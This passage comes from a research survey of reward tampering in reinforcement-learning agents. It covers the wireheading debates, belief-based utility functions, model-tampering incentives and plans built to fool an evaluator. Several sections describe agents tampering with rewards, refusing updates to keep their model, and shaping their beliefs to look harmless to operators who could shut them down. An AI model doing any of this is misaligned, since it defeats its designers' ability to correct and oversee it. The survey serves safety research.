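Turner acknowledges that some theorems guarantee an agent will find the highest-reward policy, but says they assume much more exploration than a real agent could survive. If the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find a drug rewarding enough would end up crossing the world to take it. Turner exempts AIXI from the argument because its designers wrote reward maximisation into it. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is somewhat more likely than before, because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins.

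Cohen argues that a capable agent has to work out what it should be doing as it acts. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Cohen calls this observation the agent's reward, and the agent could interfere with it. This is a good argument that such an agent would track the score. It is harder to say whether the agent would still prefer a high score to winning if it could get one without the other, because its training may never have separated the two.

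An answer posted in *when is reward ever the optimization target* gives an example of how a network could come to track reward. A network without memory learns to pull the left of two levers, and keeps pulling it after the experimenter moves the reward to the right lever. A network that receives its own reward history, and trains through many such swaps, can learn to switch levers after about five failures, without further training. Simple reinforcement learning has then produced a network that responds to reward much as a planner would, but the network never has a chance to tamper with its reward in this example.

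### The drug that nobody has tried

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that learn a policy without a world model. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes makes a related argument about agents that plan. He argues that such an agent pursues whatever its learned value function rates highly, which is usually not the reward signal.

One reason an agent may understand its reward signal without strongly desiring it is that learning stops once predictions are correct. Suppose a child learns that eating sweets brings a reward of 1, and comes to value eating them at 1. The child later learns that a certain brain signal accompanies the same reward. The sweets already predict the reward, so the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the child doesn't learn to value the brain signal. Byrnes expects many agents to acquire at most a weak desire for reward, which competes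 with their other desires.

Byrnes compares tampering to an addictive drug. Taking it once would change a person's values and make them want it again, but they decide whether to take the first dose based on the values they already have. Understanding how the drug works does not by itself make someone crave it. Similarly, a robot that values clean floors could understand exactly how to overwrite its scoring program and still reject the plan.

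As with the broken camera, the objection is that a value function that has learned to predict reward may rate the drug highly before the first dose. Suppose one robot's evaluator has learned "clean floors score 1" and another's has learned "whatever makes the program output 1 scores 1". The two evaluators agree on every floor either robot has seen. But if the program is overwritten to output 1 while the floor is half dirty, the first evaluator gives that outcome 0.5 and the second gives it 1.

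This is the same ambiguity as in the magic box, so the disagreement is partly about how an agent responds to it. Cohen's agent is unsure what its reward depends on but tries to maximise it anyway, so it has a reason to run the test. Byrnes's agent acts on its learned values, with no underlying aim to maximise reward, so it would run the test only if those values favoured it. Which description fits better probably depends on how the evaluator generalises to situations outside its training data, which neither argument settles.

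Even without planning, the robot could bump into the white wall while exploring and receive a real reward of 1, and its value function would then start to favour the wall. Turner advises keeping the reward button out of the agent's reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

Training in imagination may weaken that safeguard. Cohen points out that evolution could select people only on what really happened, so it has had little time to adapt them to contraception or sperm banks. An agent with a world model can practise in situations that have never occurred and unlearn habits that stop producing reward there. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined trajectories, so in principle it could learn to tamper without ever having done so. It would first need a model that correctly predicted the reward for tampering, and a policy that sometimes tried tampering in imagination.

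Among possible remedies, Cohen favours agents with short horizons and agents that are pessimistic about the unfamiliar. A pessimistic agent keeps many models that fit its experience and judges each plan by the worst outcome any of them predicts. With enough models, at least one will predict that a radically new plan goes badly. MOPO and MOReL use similar caution to guard against errors in the model. Pessimism could deter an agent even from tampering that would have worked, as long as the agent had never tried it.

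### What experiments have tested

The clearest demonstrations of planned tampering come from the grid worlds of Majha and colleagues, where small approximations of AIXI stepped on a tile that corrupted their reward process. The set-up strongly favored tampering. An honest agent had to find a dispenser in an unknown location, and the dispenser gave reward only some of the time. In the version that replaced the reward signal, the tile set the reward to about 10¹⁶, the largest integer the programming language could safely represent.

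Majha and colleagues also used causal diagrams to work out which parts of itself an agent would have reason to change. For example, an agent gains from falsifying its observations if its reward depends on them, but not if the reward comes directly from the state of the world. But their simulated agents maximise reward by design, so the experiments can't help decide between Cohen and Turner.

None of the work on Dreamer-style or MuZero-style agents discussed so far shows an agent planning to tamper with its reward. That is weak evidence of safety, because the agents in those games and simulators generally had no way to reach the code that computed their scores. MuZero might also struggle with a tampering plan many steps long, as it did with the distant change of reward in the hill task.

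A direct test would put such an agent in an environment where tampering is possible and let it learn how the mechanism works without experiencing the resulting reward. If the agent then deliberately tampered, its evaluator must have predicted the reward from tampering before the agent ever received it. If the agent began tampering only after receiving that reward by accident, that would support Byrnes's account.

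## Rewards computed from the agent's own beliefs

A designer could compute the cleaning robot's reward from its belief state instead of its camera image. Looking at the white wall would then earn the robot no extra reward, because it would still believe that the floor was dusty. But the reward would now depend on the robot's model, which the robot might have reason to interfere with.

### Scoring what the model infers

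*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed computing rewards from the agent's own beliefs as an answer to the delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations. Ordinary human judgement inspired the idea. For example, Hibbard can't see or hear the family dogs, but infers that they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are reasonably happy.

The proposed agent first learns a model q, the most probable one given its history h of actions and observations. The model assigns probabilities to the possible sequences z of hidden states, and the utility of the history is an average over them:

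u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

If a clean floor has a utility of 1 and a dirty floor 0, the robot's utility is the probability its model assigns to the floor being clean.

Suppose the probability that the floor is clean is 20% before the agent sees the camera image. From a normal position, the image looks spotless 90% of the time if the floor is clean and 10% of the time if it is dirty. A spotless image therefore raises the probability to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. At the wall, the image is white whether or not the floor is clean, so it provides no evidence and the probability stays at 20%.

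This works only if the model represents how the wall affects the image. A model that had learned to expect spotless images at the wall, but didn't represent the wall itself, could account for them only with a clean floor, so it would predict that driving there cleans the floor. That is an error in the model, so better predictions would keep the robot away from the wall, unlike with the original reward.

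In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent with an inaccurate one will have simpler and more serious problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. This is a fair point about large errors, but a model could be accurate in everyday situations and still be wrong about one unusual camera position.

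### Why the agent keeps looking

Hibbard gives two examples of agents that avoid the delusion box. In one, the agent in effect guesses the state of a hidden coin that is tossed again every four steps. It earns 1 for each correct guess about the next step, and can either watch the coin or overwrite what it sees. If it always watches, it is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so it averages 3.5/4 = 0.875. If it always overwrites its view, it averages 0.5. However, it needs to look only once per toss, so overwriting its view on the other three steps would not lower its average.

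In the other example, the agent has to guess a variable it never sees but can work out from two that it does see. It could rely on memory for a while, but at every step there is a 1% chance of a random change, so its memory becomes less reliable over time. Hibbard notes that if the environment were deterministic, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep observing.

Both examples reward correct guesses, so information directly increases the expected reward. For a robot that gets utility from a clean floor, looking helps only because the robot can then act on what it sees. If it is 20% sure that the floor is clean, its average estimate after looking will also be 20%, because the possible increases and decreases balance out. But suppose the dust is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the hall, and the robot has time to sweep only one of them. Looking first raises its chance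 of ending with a clean floor from 50% to 100%. A robot with no decisions left to make would have no reason either to keep its camera clear or to cover it.

### Finding the dust in a learned model

The designer has to define the utility function before the agent learns its model, without knowing how the model will represent dust. Hibbard proposes writing a specification that the agent later matches to something in the model. A specification might be "1 when John Smith is healthy", with a name, an address and photographs to identify him. If it matches nothing in the model, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. The method can't work if the designers know nothing about the environment.

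The match may also change as the agent learns. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the proposal, points out that the utility must depend on the agent's entire history because the model does. A new observation can therefore change both what the agent thinks has happened and what the reward refers to.

DreamerV3's reward predictor also takes an internal state as input. However, it learns from the rewards the agent received, including any from the white wall, so it is not Hibbard's kind of solution.

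Even a well-designed reward function can't use information that the belief state lacks. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the agent's progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. Their grid world with fake diamonds meets this condition because the agent can clear the fakes from its view, so predicting what it might see still requires information about the real diamonds. If a cover on the robot's camera could never come off, training a model only to predict images would not encourage it to keep track of the dust.

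### When the agent can change its model

The robot might still get reward by overwriting its own record of where the dust is. It would plan to do so if it scored plans using the beliefs it will hold afterwards, because overwriting would then look better than sweeping. Sweeping looks better if the robot scores plans using its present model, which predicts that the dust will still be there after the record is overwritten. Using the present model extends current-RF optimisation from the reward function to the agent's beliefs.

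Further training can also change a model, without any tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that two models can encode the same belief differently. Before retraining, (0.9, 0.1) might mean a 90% chance that the floor is clean. Afterward, the model might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes the first number as the probability of a clean floor would then give a reward of 0.1 when the floor is 90% likely to be clean and 0.9 when it is 90% likely to be dirty. The robot would have reason to spread dust.

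How an agent responds to this prospect depends on whether it takes future changes of aim into account:

| Agent | How it plans | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | It predicts that it will act on later models | It may have reason to preserve its present model |
| TI-ignoring | It plans as if its present model will guide all its actions | It has no reason to influence later models |

Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the TI-ignoring agent doesn't expect to use its later models as evidence about the world.

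An agent may refuse to learn in order to preserve its model. Suppose the TI-considering robot expects an update to raise the floor's average cleanliness from 0.8 to 0.9 if the code keeps its meaning, but to reduce it to 0.1 if that meaning flips. It would accept the update only if the chance of a flip was below 12.5%. If its design allows it to plan for such a change, it could instead arrange for the reward function to change along with the model.

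The TI-ignoring robot would neither resist nor seek the update. This makes it easier to retrain, but the robot would still start spreading dust if the code flipped. The designers would then have to notice and correct the reward function.

Hibbard proves that an agent able to rewrite itself will keep its own program if it changes only for a strict improvement, its discount factor is constant, and the environment can't read or write the program. Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its model, but that it has to judge a new model by how well it explains past experience, not by the utility that the old model predicts. Standard training also keeps predicted utility out of model learning, by fitting the world model only to real data.

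### When the assumptions fail

A fixed reward function is probably unrealistic, because designers would need to adjust it as the model's code changed. This could give the agent a reason to interfere with the adjustments. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about the reward function as well as the model, so that it has no reason to influence either.

The model stops being private if people inspect it. If operators read the robot's belief state and switch the robot off whenever they find something alarming, the beliefs affect the world without the robot doing anything. Even a TI-ignoring robot could then benefit from a model whose beliefs look harmless. Designers need readable beliefs to write a good reward function, but they lose the guarantee if they also act on what they read.

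An agent that decides where to explore also chooses its model's training data. The two results allow for this because they assume that actions can affect the model. A TI-considering robot might stay out of rooms whose images could change its code. A TI-ignoring robot wouldn't avoid those rooms, but it wouldn't visit them to improve its model either. It would explore only to find facts that its current model could use. A bonus for collecting useful data would give it a reason to influence its model.

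The TI-ignoring robot can also change its model by accident. If it spent most of its time in one bright kitchen, retraining might make the model confuse bright floors with clean ones. Training could reinforce such accidents if designers strengthen whatever actions came before high rewards and calculate those rewards with the updated model. Actions that happened to shift the model towards high-scoring beliefs would then become more common, even though the robot never planned this. Everitt and colleagues' result doesn't cover a robot trained this way, because the training favours high scores from later models. They cite analyses suggesting that some versions of Sarsa may naturally produce TI-considering agents, while methods like Q-learning may produce TI-ignoring ones.

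### When a new model replaces the old one

A more radical change to the agent's model can remove the things that its goal was about. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, its goal is no longer defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that a model contains.

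If an agent's goal concerns only its observations, replacing its world model doesn't affect the goal, because the possible observations stay the same. But the agent can fake those observations. Defining the goal in terms of the model makes faking them pointless, but the goal then depends on a model that may be replaced.

De Blanc translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then applies the old utility function. With a good translation, if you translate a state, predict the result of an action in the other model, and translate back, you should get nearly the same prediction as without translating. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc's program looks for the pair of translations, one in each direction, that minimises the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence.

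In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and matched the middle of the five positions about equally to the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. If it had wanted to stand one step from that end, the same translation would have given the new position one step from the end a utility of 1 and the middle position about 0.5, which also seems reasonable.

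This method should also repair the flipped code, because it compares how states behave and ignores their labels. "Clean" and "dirty" lead to different images, so the program could match each to its counterpart even if the order had changed. However, de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It handles only models with finitely many states and becomes impractical for large ones. De Blanc leaves open how to handle new sensors, continuous models or time steps of different lengths. The corridor is also an easy case, since the new model has the same structure with one extra position. The right answer is much less clear in the temperature example.

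### Beliefs that the reward function misreads

Belief-based rewards can fail even when the agent's model is stable and accurate. According to Everitt and colleagues, they prevent tampering with observations only if the reward function can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. If the robot blows the dust into the air, its belief state correctly records a bare floor and a cloud of dust, but a reward function developed in ordinary rooms may check only the floor and reward the robot while the dust is still in the room.

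As with the white wall, comparing imagined and real returns would not expose this mistake, unless the robot imagined a high-scoring belief that it never reached in reality.

The way a reward function treats uncertainty can also give the agent a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 whenever it is at least 50% sure that the floor is clean, and it is now 60% sure. If it doesn't look, it gets 1. If it looks and learns the truth, it gets 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so it does better by not looking. Hibbard's formula avoids this by averaging over the possibilities, which gives an expected reward of 0.6 either way. Raising the threshold to 90% reverses the incentive, because the robot then gets nothing unless it looks. Everitt and colleagues similarly recommend giving the reward only once it is clear that the task is done.

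### Plans that fool the agent's own evaluator

Turner argued in 2022 that such weaknesses are especially dangerous in an agent that aims for a high evaluation. Suppose one part of the agent proposes plans, another part grades them, and the agent's goal is to find the plan with the highest grade. Some plans will get better grades than they deserve, and the agent has an incentive to find them. It can do this without tampering with the grader. For example, the grade could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after thinking about it for a while. Nobody can now interfere with Einstein, but a plan could still earn a high rating by being persuasive instead of good.

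Any search tends to favour overrated plans, but Turner argues that this gets much worse when an agent aims for a high grade. In Turner's example, a mother wants her two children to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever the mother would judge to be hard work. Both may make mistakes, but only the second child gains anything by looking for ways to mislead her. Turner was about 95% confident that designers will not produce a grader that can withstand an agent planning for high grades.

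An obvious reply is to search less. Suppose the evaluator's score is badly wrong for one plan in a million. An agent that picks five plans at random has a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding such a plan, while one that picks five million has a 99% chance. Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening robot fits this pattern, since it succeeded only with the weakest search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) likewise argues that a system is more likely to exploit a model that helps train it if the system has more computing power to find exploits, or if the model directly supplies the training signal.

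But real agents don't pick plans at random. Critics of Turner's argument point out that the safety of considering only a few plans depends on where those plans come from. If the agent learned in training which kinds of plan get high grades, most of the search for such plans happened before it considered its five plans.

Turner's own solution is for the agent to use the values by which it judges plans to guide which plans it thinks of. Someone who wants diamonds doesn't try to invent the most convincing case for buying a worthless stone, because they can foresee that doing so won't get them any diamonds. An agent that could predict the effects of its own thinking might avoid misleading ideas in the same way. Turner sketches an agent that starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes at a time, and adopts a change if the agent predicts that it will lead to more diamonds.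 This procedure alone is still a search for a high evaluation, since it continues until the agent can find no improvement, so any protection has to come from the kinds of change that the agent proposes.

MuZero relies on its policy prior, which is some evidence that the source of the plans matters. But the prior protects the search by favouring familiar actions, not by predicting which plans would mislead it.

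Another suggestion is for the agent to treat its evaluator as a fallible estimate of what it wants. It could then predict that the plan "search as widely as possible and do whatever scores highest" would probably turn out badly, and reject it. The agent would need some idea of what the evaluator is meant to estimate, which designers may find no easier to supply than a good evaluator.

Critics mainly object that Turner's solution moves the problem into training. Suppose a robot holds a picture of a diamond in front of its camera, and the designers mistake it for a real diamond and reward the robot. The robot may come to value pictures of diamonds, and will then make as many as it can without fooling itself. To prevent this, the designers have to judge the robot's behaviour correctly during training, which is much the same problem as building a good grader.

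Defenders of Turner's view reply that the designers have to judge only what the robot does in training, whereas a grader has to be robust to every plan that a more capable robot might later imagine. The critics answer that a good grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan and reject any plan that would make the robot too clever for it to judge. A reward based on beliefs makes some of that reasoning available to the grader. The robot that blows dust into the air has to represent the cloud to predict where the dust will settle, so a reward function that could recognise the cloud would not reward the plan.
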